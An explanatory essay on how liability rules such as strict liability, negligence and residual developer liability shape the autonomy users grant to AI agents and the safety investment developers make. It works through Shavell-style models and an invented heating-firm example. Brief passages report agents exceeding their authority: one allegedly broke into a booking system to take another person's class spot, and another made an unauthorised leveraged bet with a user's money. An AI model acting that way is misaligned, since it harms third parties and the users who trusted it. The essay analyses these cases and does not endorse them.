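# How liability rules shape how much autonomy users grant to AI agents

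## What does a user decide when handing a task to an AI agent, and what does liability add?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that acts in other programs on someone's behalf. It can send an email or pay a bill, while an ordinary chatbot only writes text for a person to use. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm caused to someone else. When an agent makes a harmful mistake, the law can require payment from the user (the person or firm that gave it the task), the developer (the firm that built and sold it), or both. If neither has to pay, the victim bears the loss. People who expect to pay for accidents tend to act differently beforehand. Economists have studied this effect since the 1960s, mostly for cars, factories and consumer products.

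In a hypothetical case, the owner of a heating-repair firm with eight employees connects an agent to the firm's inbox, accounting software and bank account, and lets it answer customers and pay suppliers' invoices. This goes well for months. Then a customer writes that her boiler has gone out and smells odd, and the agent, relying on an old message about a different boiler model, tells her to relight it. Doing so starts a fire that damages the flat next door. The same week, the agent misreads an invoice from a small parts workshop and pays a company with a similar name instead, so the workshop cannot pay its staff on time. The neighbour and the workshop are third parties, because the agent harmed them and they are neither its user nor its developer. The neighbour had never dealt with the heating firm.

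The firm is invented, but agents have already been accused of harming outsiders in smaller ways. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took another person's spot.

### What the owner and the developer each choose

Long before the fire, the owner had to decide which tasks to hand over. She could have given the agent the invoices and kept the inbox. Economists call the amount of a risky activity someone does the activity level, and they distinguish it from care, the precautions taken while doing it. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a driver, whose activity level is the number of miles driven and whose care includes slowing down for curves. The owner's activity level is the number of tasks she delegates.

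She also had to decide which actions need her approval. The agent might answer questions about opening hours by itself but hold any message that mentions gas for her to review. It might pay known suppliers up to $500 and leave all other payments for her to approve. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a human approving its actions or taking over. An approval rule is a form of care, but removing the bank connection altogether looks more like a cut in activity, so the two categories overlap a little.

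Finally, the owner decides how closely to monitor the agent, meaning how much effort to spend reading its work or standing ready to step in. Monitoring covers both the messages sent without approval and the approvals themselves, since an owner who approves messages without reading them carefully has granted more autonomy than her settings suggest. Her attention will be harder for a court to judge than her settings, because it mostly leaves no record.

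Products on sale offer users much the same choices. With Anthropic's *Claude for small business*, an owner picks which tools to connect, which workflows to switch on and how often the agent asks for approval. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says the owner can approve the plan first or, "when you're ready," let the agent run the whole job. Payroll is an exception, because the agent prepares it but the owner has to submit it.

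The developer chose that exception, which shows that the owner can choose only from what the developer offers. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can decide how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from lowest to highest: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer can still make a very capable agent stop before every payment.

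The developer also chooses how much to spend on making harm less likely. This safety investment includes better training data, testing before release and safeguards such as a block on gas-safety advice. The price the developer sets affects how many firms buy the agent and how much work they give it. In practice, the developer may be several firms. Axios lists a model maker, a cloud provider and a company that customised the agent among those who might share responsibility with the user.

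*Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a standard of care for developers, gives some legal weight to the owner's choice of settings. If the developer provided a meaningful way to review the agent's work and the user knowingly switched to autonomous mode, the interaction log should show that the user relaxed control. But the proposal does not treat that one switch as covering every act with legal consequences. On this view, the owner's decision to let the agent answer emails on its own would count against her, but it would not excuse a developer whose agent gave instructions about gas.

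### The rules that decide who pays

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If the owner is strictly liable, she pays for the neighbour's flat even if she had told the agent to hold every message about gas and the filter missed this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains the intuition with a mess on someone else's property: whoever made it should clean it up, and how hard they tried to avoid making it is beside the point. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.)

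Under negligence, by contrast, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires, a level called due care. An owner who let the agent answer safety questions without reading its replies would probably fall short of due care. An owner who sent all such questions to a technician might well meet it, and would then owe the neighbour nothing. Negligence is the usual rule, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*; strict liability mostly applies to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

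Courts decide whether someone was negligent by comparing what they did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. An owner who honestly misunderstood the approval settings can therefore still be at fault.

Under the best-known test of how much care is due, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Expected harm is the probability of an accident times the loss it would cause. If one payment in a thousand goes astray and each stray payment causes a $5,000 loss, the expected harm is $5 per payment. Shavell doubts that judges do this calculation. He thinks they roughly weigh risk against the burden of avoiding it, often guided by a sense of fairness, and reach similar results.

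Product liability is the responsibility of those who make or sell a product for harm caused by a defect in it. It gives the neighbour a possible claim against the developer, with whom she has no contract. In the United States, product liability is only partly strict, because when a claim concerns a product's design, courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, which is close to asking about negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, says that courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as a matter of design. Whether product liability applies also depends on the kind of loss. The European Union's product liability directive does not cover money lost purely through a payment error, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), so the law could treat the burnt flat and the unpaid workshop differently even though one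 agent caused both.

Contributory negligence is a victim's failure to take due care for his own protection, and as a full defence it leaves him with the whole loss. If the workshop had printed the wrong account number on its invoice and the heating firm had also been careless, the workshop would bear the whole loss under that rule, but the two would share it under comparative negligence. Similarly, if the agent loses the owner's money and she sues the developer, the developer can argue that she should have been checking the agent's work.

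### Why economists add up the costs

Economists compare these rules by adding up what people spend on prevention, the expected harm that remains, and the benefits people lose when they give up something useful. By this measure, a rule is better if it makes the total smaller. Counting only the accidents prevented would leave out the lost benefits. The heating firm, for example, can prevent all of the agent's accidents by switching it off, but then customers who write at nine in the evening wait until morning and the owner spends her weekend on invoices.

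In a made-up example, a single payment carries the $5 of expected harm from above. A quick look by the owner takes $2 worth of her time and cuts the error rate to one in 5,000. Expected harm falls to $1, so the total, including the check, is $3. A second look by her bookkeeper costs another $2 and cuts the error rate to one in 10,000. That lowers expected harm by only 50 cents and raises the total to $4.50, so the second look isn't worth it. The owner also has to decide whether to delegate the payment at all. If the agent saves $10 of office work, delegating with one quick look is worthwhile. If it saves only $1, she is better off paying the invoice by hand, assuming she makes no mistakes herself.

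Now suppose the outsiders bear the whole loss and cannot recover any of it. The look still costs the owner $2, but the $4 it saves goes to the outsiders, so a purely self-interested owner skips it. She also hands the agent the invoice that saves her $1, because others bear the expected harm. This is why people who do not bear a harm take too little care, and Shavell adds that they also do too much of the risky activity. Herbosch makes the same point about developers, who may forgo further safety spending if they expect liability claims to cost less than the precautions.

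Real owners do not want to burn down flats, and Herbosch grants that ethics and reputation matter alongside money. The argument holds as long as money has some influence. That influence can also make developers too cautious. If they had to pay for every misuse of their tools, including misuse by users who knew the risks, they might hold back tools that do more good than harm, and those lost benefits should be counted along with the harms.

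### Compensation and fairness

Most lawyers would find this a strange way to talk about the neighbour. They would say that accident law exists to get her flat repaired, and that whoever wrongly damaged it ought to pay. Shavell acknowledges that this is the traditional view, but replies that private and social insurance could compensate victims about as well, and that the distinctive thing liability can do is change behaviour. His reply is fairly persuasive for the neighbour, who may well have home insurance, but weaker for the workshop, which probably has no insurance against a customer's software paying the wrong company.

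The economic measure leaves these concerns out by design. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) adds up costs and benefits regardless of who they fall on. A rule can produce a good total and still leave an innocent person to bear a loss. If the owner and the developer both took due care and the boiler message slipped through anyway, a negligence rule gives the neighbour nothing. Whether that is acceptable is a question of justice that the total does not settle.

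### Harm to the user and harm to everyone else

Some of the agent's mistakes hurt only the person who deployed it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines someone who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent makes an unauthorised leveraged bet instead and loses the money. If this happened to our heating-firm owner, the loss would be hers, so even without a liability rule she has a reason to limit the agent's access to the bank account and to check what it does there.

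That reason leads her to check enough only if she understands the risk. An owner who believes that the agent never misreads an instruction will check too little, even with her own savings at stake. Liability can also weaken her reason to check, as it would if a rule made the developer refund every dollar she lost, however careless she had been.

The neighbour has no such starting point. She did not choose the agent, could not adjust its settings, and had no chance to demand a lower price or a safer product in exchange for the risk. Without liability, only conscience and reputation give the owner and the developer a reason to protect her. The firm's customers and suppliers are in between, since they can take their business elsewhere after a bad experience. A single misdirected payment may harm both sides, if the workshop has to wait for its money and the heating firm has to pay twice.

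The effect of a liability rule depends on whose loss it shifts, and to whom. Shifting a loss can change how much autonomy users grant, how much they monitor the agent, and how much developers invest in safety, but these need not change together. An owner who learns that she will be liable for payments the agent makes by mistake might leave its permissions alone and start reading every invoice, or she might cut off its access to the bank and stop reading invoices. A developer who learns that it will be liable might spend more on testing. It might also just remove the setting that lets the agent pay bills without asking.

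## What if only one party can prevent the harm?

Economists usually start with the unilateral accident, whose risk only one party can reduce. Shavell's examples are an aeroplane that crashes into a building and a burst water main that floods a basement, where the victims could probably have done little. The neighbour whose flat burned was in much the same position, but the heating-firm owner and the developer can each usually do something about the agent's mistakes. A rule's effect on one of them is easier to see when the other's behaviour is fixed, so we will assume for now that the developer has finished its work and only the owner can change the risk.

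### The cheapest mix of care and harm

Let x be what the owner spends on care for one task, including the value of her time. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and let H be the harm an accident causes. In the model that Shavell set out in his 1987 book on accident law, the best level of care is the x that minimises the cost of care plus expected harm:

x + p(x)H

Call that level x*. At x*, the last dollar of care cuts expected harm by exactly one dollar:

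−p′(x*)H = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the accident probability for each extra dollar of care. It is negative, hence the minus sign. Another dollar of care would prevent more than a dollar of harm below x* and less than a dollar above it.

In the earlier payment example, x* was the owner's quick look, which cost $2 and prevented $4 of expected harm. A second look would have cost another $2 but prevented only 50 cents more.

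With no liability, a self-interested owner spends nothing on care. Under strict liability, she pays the total cost, x + p(x)H, so she chooses x*.

Negligence leads to the same level of care, x*, provided that the court sets due care at that level. Spending x* already frees her from liability, so she has no reason to spend more. If she spends less, she also pays for the accidents, and her cost becomes x + p(x)H. Since x* minimizes this sum, her cost is at least x* + p(x*)H, which is more than the x* she would spend by taking due care.

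A court has to find out only the size of the loss under strict liability, but under negligence it also has to find out how careful the owner was and how careful she should have been.

### Choosing how much autonomy to grant

The owner now chooses how much autonomy the agent has on a task. More autonomy saves her more office work but exposes outsiders to more expected harm. The figures below are invented and are in dollars per task. Medium autonomy counts as due care.

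| Autonomy | Saving | Expected harm | Owner keeps: no liability | Owner keeps: strict liability | Owner keeps: negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Medium | 60 | 15 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| High | 80 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Subtracting expected harm from savings gives low, medium and high autonomy net values of 15, 45 and 20, so medium is best. With no liability, the owner picks high autonomy because she keeps the full saving of 80 while other people bear the expected harm of 60. Under strict liability, she pays for the harm, so her gain equals the net value and she picks medium. Under negligence, she also picks medium, because it saves her 60 without exposing her to damages, while high autonomy would leave her with 20 after expected damages.

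Reducing the agent's autonomy works like care in Shavell's model, and its cost is the savings the user gives up. Going from high to medium autonomy costs her 20 and prevents 45 in expected harm. Going from medium to low would cost another 40 and prevent only 10 more.

She makes the same choice under both rules, but she is 15 better off under negligence, and outsiders bear that 15. The difference matters once she chooses which tasks to delegate.

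### Tasks that aren't worth delegating

Suppose customers also ask the firm for copies of old service records. Only medium autonomy is practical, because checking the agent's work at low autonomy takes as long as doing the job by hand, and high autonomy would be far too risky. The agent saves the owner 10 per request but causes 15 of expected harm, perhaps because it sometimes sends one customer's records to another. Each delegated request therefore makes people as a whole 5 worse off.

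Under strict liability she would save 10 and expect to pay 15, so she handles the requests herself. Under negligence she owes nothing because she has taken due care, so she delegates them and saves the 10. The central result of Shavell's 1980 article is that negligence can make people careful each time they do something risky, but gives them no reason to do it less often.

He gives figures for walking a dog. Each walk costs 3 in care, such as keeping the dog on a leash, and 10 in expected harm to strangers. The first walk is worth 40 to the owner, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2. Only the first two walks are worth their full cost of 13, so a strictly liable owner stops after two. Under negligence the owner takes a third walk, because 9 is more than the 3 spent on care. With no liability the owner takes all four walks and doesn't use the leash. If b(z) is the total value of doing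 something z times, people continue until b′(z) = x* + p(x*)H under strict liability, and until b′(z) = x* under negligence.

The rules differ by the expected harm that remains after due care. If that harm is a few cents per task, as it may be for rescheduling appointments, the choice of rule hardly affects how much the owner delegates. If it is $15, the choice affects every task that saves her less than $15. AI could widen this gap. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) point out in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that opaque AI systems can increase the number of accidents that happen even though everyone behaved properly.

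Courts can narrow it in some ways. One is to treat doing something at all as negligent when it is very dangerous and has little value. An influential summary of American tort law gives the example of driving down an icy mountain road without a good reason. A court might treat letting an agent give gas-safety advice similarly. Shavell also shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, a court applying negligence should demand somewhat more care than x*, partly because this discourages the activity.

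Courts could instead apply strict liability, which American courts generally reserve for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, since it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread. If courts keep this requirement, even a dangerous use of AI agents could be exempt from strict liability once it became common.

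However, strict liability leads to the right number of delegated tasks only if the owner receives all of the benefit. Suppose customers gain 8 from getting their records the same day, and the owner can't charge them for it. The total benefit is then 18 and the expected harm is 15, so the agent should do the work, but a strictly liable owner still refuses because her own benefit is only 10. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence for AI developers partly on this ground. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also counts benefits to others among the few features of AI that call for adjustments to existing law. The activity-level argument for strict liability is therefore strongest where the user gets most of the benefit and strangers bear most of the harm.

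All of this is theory. In 2002, Shavell described the empirical work on liability and accidents as somewhat limited, and the studies he cited were mainly about cars.

### When autonomy counts as care

In the table, a court could tell medium autonomy from high. Suppose it can't, because nobody kept a record of the settings. It sees only that the owner bought a reputable product and trained her staff, so it finds that she took due care. She can then choose high autonomy, save 80 and pay no damages. Negligence doesn't limit her choice of autonomy, just as it didn't limit the number of record requests.

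Shavell explains that people tend to choose their activity level badly under negligence only because courts leave it out of due care, and that they will also tend to choose badly on anything else courts leave out. One of his examples is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A driver who pays for every accident has a reason to look often enough. Under negligence, the law gives him no reason to do so if no court will ever know how often he looked.

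Whether autonomy counts as care or as activity depends on the evidence. A court can easily include a $500 payment limit in due care because the limit is stored in the agent's settings, but it is much harder to include whether the owner actually read the messages she approved.

Several proposals would make more of the user's choices visible. *Delegation Rights (2026)* would hold the agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs, and the user responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, proposes a scale of agent autonomy that courts and insurers could use to assess responsibility. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability would compensate victims better when no evidence of the interaction survives.

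Logs would solve only part of the problem. Shavell thinks courts ignore activity levels partly because they can't easily find out how often someone did something, and partly because they can't judge how much it was worth. A court could learn from an agent's log that it handled 4,000 record requests last year, but not whether each one saved the owner $10 or $20, and the case for delegating the requests depends on the amount saved.

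### When only the developer can reduce the risk

Suppose the agent runs alone, and its owner has no settings to adjust and no way to check its work in time. Only the developer can then make it safer. This situation may become more common. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue that more autonomous systems shift control from users to producers, which may justify shifting responsibility to producers as well.

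In another invented example, the agent causes 30 of expected harm per task if the developer spends nothing on safety. Standard testing costs 5 per task and reduces the harm to 12. Extended testing costs 12 and reduces it to 8. The combined cost of testing and harm is 30 with no testing, 17 with standard testing and 20 with extended testing, so standard testing is best. A strictly liable developer chooses standard testing because the developer pays for both the testing and the harm. Under negligence, the developer also chooses it if courts set due care at that level, and then pays for the testing but not for the remaining 12 of harm.

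Next, the developer's engineers suggest a research project that would cost another 3 per task and cut the remaining harm from 12 to 4. Under strict liability the developer funds it, since spending 3 saves 8 in damages. Under negligence the developer funds it only if a court would otherwise find it negligent, and a court may never learn that the project was possible. Shavell's rear-view mirror problem applies here too, and he expects firms to underinvest in safety research that courts don't count as part of due care.

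A negligence rule may even discourage a developer from looking into a risk. Shavell notes that starting research can create evidence that the harm could have been prevented. If the developer then drops the project, a victim's lawyer can point to the files. But a developer that can't predict how much research a court will later expect may do too much.

In the model, strict liability avoids both problems because the developer pays regardless of what it knew or tried. Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can remove the incentive to avoid investigating and disclosing risks. That seems plausible, because a published test result can help a victim prove that the agent caused the harm, and so increase what the developer pays even under strict liability. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments also need to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs.

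When only the developer pays for the harm, neither rule gives the owner a reason to delegate less. She hands over every task that saves her anything, unless the agent's price reflects that harm.

### When courts get due care wrong

Suppose that courts are too lenient and treat high autonomy as due care. The owner then picks high autonomy, saves 80 and pays nothing, and the net value of the task falls from 45 to 20. Courts could end up this lenient because of the requirement that harm be foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind (2026)* argues that negligence is hard to apply to users because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and the user cannot always foresee them. Courts that accept this argument will excuse a good deal of autonomy, at least until the risks of agents become common knowledge.

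Suppose instead that courts are too strict and accept only low autonomy. If the owner complies, she saves 20. If she chooses medium anyway, she expects to save 60 and pay 15, which leaves her with 45. So she chooses medium and pays for the accidents, just as she would under strict liability. She also stops delegating the record requests, and the court's mistake leads to the best result in this example.

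An excessive standard would reduce autonomy too far if low autonomy were nearly as convenient. If low autonomy saved the user 48, she would comply, and the net value would be 43 instead of 45. The loss is small because she obeys an excessive standard only when she gives up little by obeying. In this model, then, leniency can raise autonomy far more than predictable severity lowers it.

Unpredictable courts can lead people to take too much care. In one of Shavell's examples, moderate care costs 3 and is all the law requires, but a third of the time the court mistakes it for no care. With expected harm of 10, the expected total cost of moderate care, including liability, is 6.3. High care costs 5, and courts misjudge it so rarely that its expected total cost is about 5.5. People therefore choose high care, even though courts are just as likely to overestimate moderate care as to underestimate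 it.

The same error rates would not change the owner's choice in the table. She would keep about 55 at medium autonomy and about 20 at low. Uncertainty lowers autonomy mainly where a little more supervision adds little burden.

It also favours precautions that are easy to prove. Shavell describes a doctor who listens carefully to a patient's heart and then orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because a court can verify the test. The owner might similarly turn on approval prompts for everything and click through them. The agent would formally have less autonomy, but she might monitor it no better.

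### Harms that nobody traces

Many victims of an agent's mistake will never be compensated. The workshop may not find out why its money went elsewhere, or a lawyer may cost more than the loss. Li and colleagues stress that it can be hard to tell which of the many parties behind an AI system caused the harm.

Let q be the share of harm the owner would pay for if she were liable. Under strict liability, medium autonomy gives her 60 − 15q and high autonomy gives her 80 − 60q, so high autonomy is better for her once q falls below 44%. Under negligence, medium autonomy gives her the full 60 because careful behaviour frees her from all damages, so she switches to high only when q falls below 33%. Unpaid harm encourages higher autonomy under both rules, but under negligence a larger share must go unpaid before she switches.

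Strict liability also does less to limit how many tasks the owner delegates. She starts delegating the record requests once she expects to pay for less than two-thirds of the harm they cause.

In principle, courts can correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/q. If half of all victims recover nothing, those who win should receive twice their loss. But a court would have to estimate q, and courts normally set damages equal to the actual loss.

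Uncertainty about who caused the harm can distort incentives in either direction. Courts normally require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Several developers' agents might send payments through the same system, with nobody able to tell which one misdirected the workshop's money. A developer whose agents handle 20% of the payments would never have to pay, while one with 60% would pay for everyone's mistakes. Shavell shows that making each firm pay in proportion to its share would restore the right incentives, as long as their products are equally risky. But victims could then sue every developer in the market over every loss.

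### Users who fear a large loss

So far we have assumed that the owner cares only about averages. But an expected harm of $15 might mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $150,000 fire, and the owner of a firm with eight employees may fear that fire much more than a certain bill of $15. Economists call such a person risk-averse. Under strict liability, fear of a large claim leads her to grant the agent less autonomy and to refuse some worthwhile tasks. For example, she turns down a task that saves $18 if she would pay more than $3 on top of the $15 to avoid the risk.

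Under negligence, she can avoid that risk by taking due care, as long as courts judge her accurately. The neighbour then bears it and may be just as worried about losing her home. A large company would probably mind the risk less than either of them, so this is mainly a problem for individuals and small firms.

Liability insurance can help, but its effect on autonomy depends on what the insurer can check. If the insurer can check the agent's settings, it can charge less for safer ones, which gives the owner a reason to choose them even with full cover. The insurer will find it much harder to check how carefully the owner reads.

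Shavell gives an example of a firm whose insurer can't observe how much care it takes. The firm could spend $10,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 million liability from 5% to 1%. With full cover it has no reason to do so, and the premium is $50,000. If the policy pays only $600,000, the firm still has $400,000 at stake, and the precaution saves it $16,000 in expected losses. It therefore takes the precaution, and the premium falls to $6,000. An owner with a policy like this would still have a reason to read her agent's messages, though a weaker one than if she had no insurance.

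## What if both the user and the developer can prevent the harm?

The heating firm's owner could have prevented the payment to the wrong company by comparing it with the invoice before it went out, and the developer could have prevented it by building an agent that is better at telling similar names apart. Economists call this a bilateral accident because both parties can reduce the risk.

### The standard model

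Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, treated safety as something that two inputs produce together. Let x be what one party spends on care and y what the other spends. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either amount rises. The best combination minimises the cost of both parties' care plus expected harm:

x + y + p(x, y)H

As in the unilateral case, the last dollar each party spends then cuts expected harm by exactly one dollar.

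In the usual version, x belongs to an injurer, such as a driver, and y to a victim, such as a pedestrian. If drivers pay for every accident, they take the right amount of care, but pedestrians expect full compensation and have no financial reason to look before they cross. Under a negligence rule, drivers still take due care, and pedestrians look because they expect to bear any loss themselves. Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence also gives both sides a reason to take care, since pedestrians who don't look lose their claim and drivers who don't slow down expect to pay. Shavell shows that under either rule neither party can gain by changing its own care, provided that courts set due care at the right level.

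Under both rules, one party takes care to meet a legal standard, and the other takes care because it bears the loss if harm occurs. Economists kept that structure when they later added activity levels to the model, as William Landes and Richard Posner did in a 1987 book on tort law.

With AI agents, the user and the developer, both possible injurers, can often prevent the harm, while the victim can do little. The algebra is the same whichever parties x and y represent. But an injured pedestrian bears her loss unless the law shifts it to someone else, whereas a developer bears nothing until a victim finds out what happened, sues and wins. A rule that relies on the prospect of bearing the loss to keep the developer careful therefore also depends on victims bringing claims.

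### An example with two precautions

Suppose the agent pays a batch of supplier invoices each month, and a payment to the wrong company costs the suppliers $1,000. The owner can monitor the batch by checking every payment against its invoice, which takes $20 worth of her time. The developer can invest in safety, and this batch's share of the cost is $25. These figures are invented.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of an error | Expected harm | Total cost |
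|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Owner monitors | 20 | 7% | 70 | 90 |
| Developer invests | 25 | 5.5% | 55 | 80 |
| Both | 45 | 2.5% | 25 | 70 |

The owner's monitoring prevents $30 of expected harm and the developer's investment prevents $45, regardless of whether the other party acts. Each precaution is worth its cost, so both parties should act.

An older idea in accident law puts the loss on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. As Shavell notes, this assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. In the example, it would pick the developer, reach a total of 80 and miss the last 10. Some proposals for AI agents use a similar test. *Delegation Rights* favours the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests looking at each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it.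 Such tests can still hold two parties responsible for two different risks. But if a court uses them to hold only one party liable for an error that both could have made rarer, the other has no reason to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes from Shavell's work that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party not exposed to liability will tend to under-invest in reducing it.

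### Why no fixed split works

Assume that the owner cannot see how much the developer has invested. (If she could, the developer might invest to win her business.) Assume also that the agent's price is the same under every liability rule.

If the user pays for all harm, the developer saves nothing by investing in safety, so it doesn't invest. The user expects this and monitors the agent, because $20 of her time saves her $30 in damages. The total cost is $90. If the developer pays for all harm, it invests in safety and the user stops monitoring, which brings the total cost to $80.

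Splitting the loss evenly gives a worse result, though it looks fairer. Monitoring still costs the owner $20 but now saves her only $15, so she stops monitoring. The developer would have to spend $25 to save $22.50, so it does nothing either. The total cost is $100, the same as with no liability.

No split of the loss gets both parties to act. The owner monitors only if she bears at least 67% of the loss (20 ÷ 30), and the developer invests only if it bears at least 56% (25 ÷ 45), which adds up to about 122%. If the owner's share is between 44% and 67%, neither of them acts, so in this example a split in that range leads to more damage than putting the whole loss on either party.

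A fixed split can work when precautions are cheap enough. If monitoring cost $9 and investing cost $18, the owner would need to bear at least 30% of the loss and the developer at least 40%, so an even split would be enough. However, most precautions come in degrees. Someone who bears half of a loss stops spending on care once the next dollar would prevent less than two dollars of harm. Both parties would take the best level of care only if each bore the whole loss, which no split can do.

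Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the same difficulty among people who work together and share what they produce. Each member bears the whole burden of working harder but receives only part of the gain, so everyone does too little. Holmstrom's remedy is a payment scheme in which the members' shares do not have to add up to what the team produced.

For accidents, the equivalent would be to charge the owner and the developer $1,000 each, with one payment going to the supplier and the other to the state. Both parties would then take care, and the total would be 70. But after an error, the owner and developer could together save up to $1,000 by quietly paying the supplier before anyone sued. Shavell mentions a related scheme in which injurers pay the state and victims bear their own losses. It gives both sides the right incentives in theory, but it leaves victims uncompensated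 and with little reason to sue.

The problem changes somewhat if the parties fear large losses. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a contract that punishes all but one member after a bad result can succeed in more cases than any other contract that balances the budget. With two parties, this would mean drawing lots to decide who pays the full $1,000, which would worry a small firm more than a guaranteed bill for $500. A court seems unlikely to do this.

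Courts sometimes divide a loss among several strictly liable defendants because letting one of them pay nothing seems unfair. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) argues that holding each injurer liable for its own contribution is intuitively appealing but leads injurers to act strategically in ways that leave society worse off.

### Making the developer pay when the user was careful

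Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule that does not divide liability into fixed shares. A careless user pays for the harm. If neither the user nor the victim was careless, the developer pays, even if its product had no defect, under what is called residual developer liability.

In the example, the court counts monitoring as due care. An owner who monitors spends $20 and owes nothing. If she doesn't monitor, she expects to pay $55 if the developer has invested in safety and $100 if it hasn't. She is better off monitoring in either case, so the developer can expect her to monitor even though she cannot see whether it has invested. The developer will then bear $70 of expected harm if it does nothing, or $25 of safety spending plus $25 of expected harm if it invests. It therefore invests, and the total cost, including the owner's $20 of monitoring, is $70.

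The two parties' payments still add up to exactly the supplier's loss. The rule avoids Holmstrom's problem because, unlike a fixed split, it depends on whether the owner monitored.

Ordinary negligence for both parties would also reach 70 if courts judged both correctly, because the owner would monitor and the developer would invest to avoid liability. But the suppliers would bear the remaining $25, and courts would have to judge the developer's safety research, which Guerra and colleagues doubt they can do. Under the residual rule, courts judge only the user and, where it matters, the victim.

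### The full model

The model in *Liability for robots II* has three parties. The user does z tasks and spends x on care for each one. The victim engages in an activity t times, such as walking past a delivery robot, and spends y on care each time. The developer spends r on research. If the user's benefit is b(z) and the victim's is v(t), the aim is to maximise:

b(z) + v(t) − zx − ty − r − (zt/r)p(x, y)H

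The last term, expected harm, rises with both activities and falls as research increases. The number of tasks does not multiply the research cost, because a safer algorithm stays safer however often people use it. Because expected harm is divided by r, more research also makes human care less useful. This is plausible for some agent errors, since checking payments achieves little once the agent almost never gets them wrong.

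At the best level of research, the last dollar again prevents a dollar of harm:

(zt/r²)p(x, y)H = 1

Solving for r gives the square root of ztp(x, y)H. If that product is 10,000, the developer should spend 100 on research, which leaves 100 of expected harm. If the number of tasks quadruples and care stays the same, the developer should spend 200. Total expected harm then rises to 200, but harm per task falls by half. These numbers depend on the formula that Guerra and colleagues chose for convenience, but it holds more generally that research protecting every user is worth more when there are more users.

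Under the residual rule, the user and the victim both take due care to avoid bearing the loss. The developer expects to pay for the harm that remains, so it chooses the best r, the one that minimises the combined cost of research and remaining harm. It has this incentive even for accidents that product liability may not cover. Guerra and colleagues distinguish malfunctions, such as bugs, from design limitations, where a robot encounters a situation nobody foresaw. If an agent failed on an unfamiliar invoice format, a court might not find a defect, but the developer would still pay if the user had been careful.

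They also expect the rule to make safer robots cheaper in a competitive market, because a robot that causes fewer accidents costs its maker less in damages. Buyers would not need to know or care which robot was safer. Makers of older robots would have a reason to offer free updates, or to lease robots instead of selling them so they could replace the dangerous ones. Software developers can often update or withdraw an old version much more easily than robot makers can.

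The model covers only robots whose human user could be careless in controlling them, even if the user only responds to warnings. If the user has no such role, the rule becomes strict liability for the developer, with a defence against careless victims. The model also treats the developer as one firm. If a model maker and the company that customised its agent split the remaining loss equally, they would face the fixed-split problem again. In the batch example, if only the model maker could do the $25 of safety work, it would save just $22.50 by doing it. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet observe their rule in practice, and they describe its effects as theoretical conjectures.

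### The number of tasks

The residual rule does not solve the problem of the record requests. Once the developer has done its safety work, one more batch adds $20 of monitoring and $25 of remaining harm. With a flat subscription, the owner bears only the $20, so she delegates a batch that saves her $30, and people as a whole lose $15.

Making the user pay for the remaining harm would correct this, but the developer would then have no reason to do safety work that courts could not verify. Shavell proved in 1980 that when the injurer and the victim are strangers, no liability rule that depends only on the victim's loss and the two parties' care can solve this kind of problem.

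Suppose a rule makes both parties take the right care. Some harm remains, and the injurer pays a share s of it while the victim bears the rest, 1 − s. The injurer chooses the right activity level only if he pays for all the harm each extra unit of activity adds, so s must equal 1. For the same reason, the victim chooses the right level only if 1 − s equals 1, so s must equal 0. No value of s meets both conditions. Due care solved this problem for monitoring, but it cannot solve it for activity levels because courts do not include them in due care.

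The choice between strict liability and negligence then depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. If drivers are strictly liable, they drive the right number of miles but pedestrians walk too much, and under negligence the reverse happens. Shavell uses this to explain why the law applies strict liability to activities such as keeping wild animals, where the injurer's activity is unusual and the victims are just going about their lives. The neighbour whose flat burned is that kind of victim, because she was only living next door and it would make no sense to discourage that.

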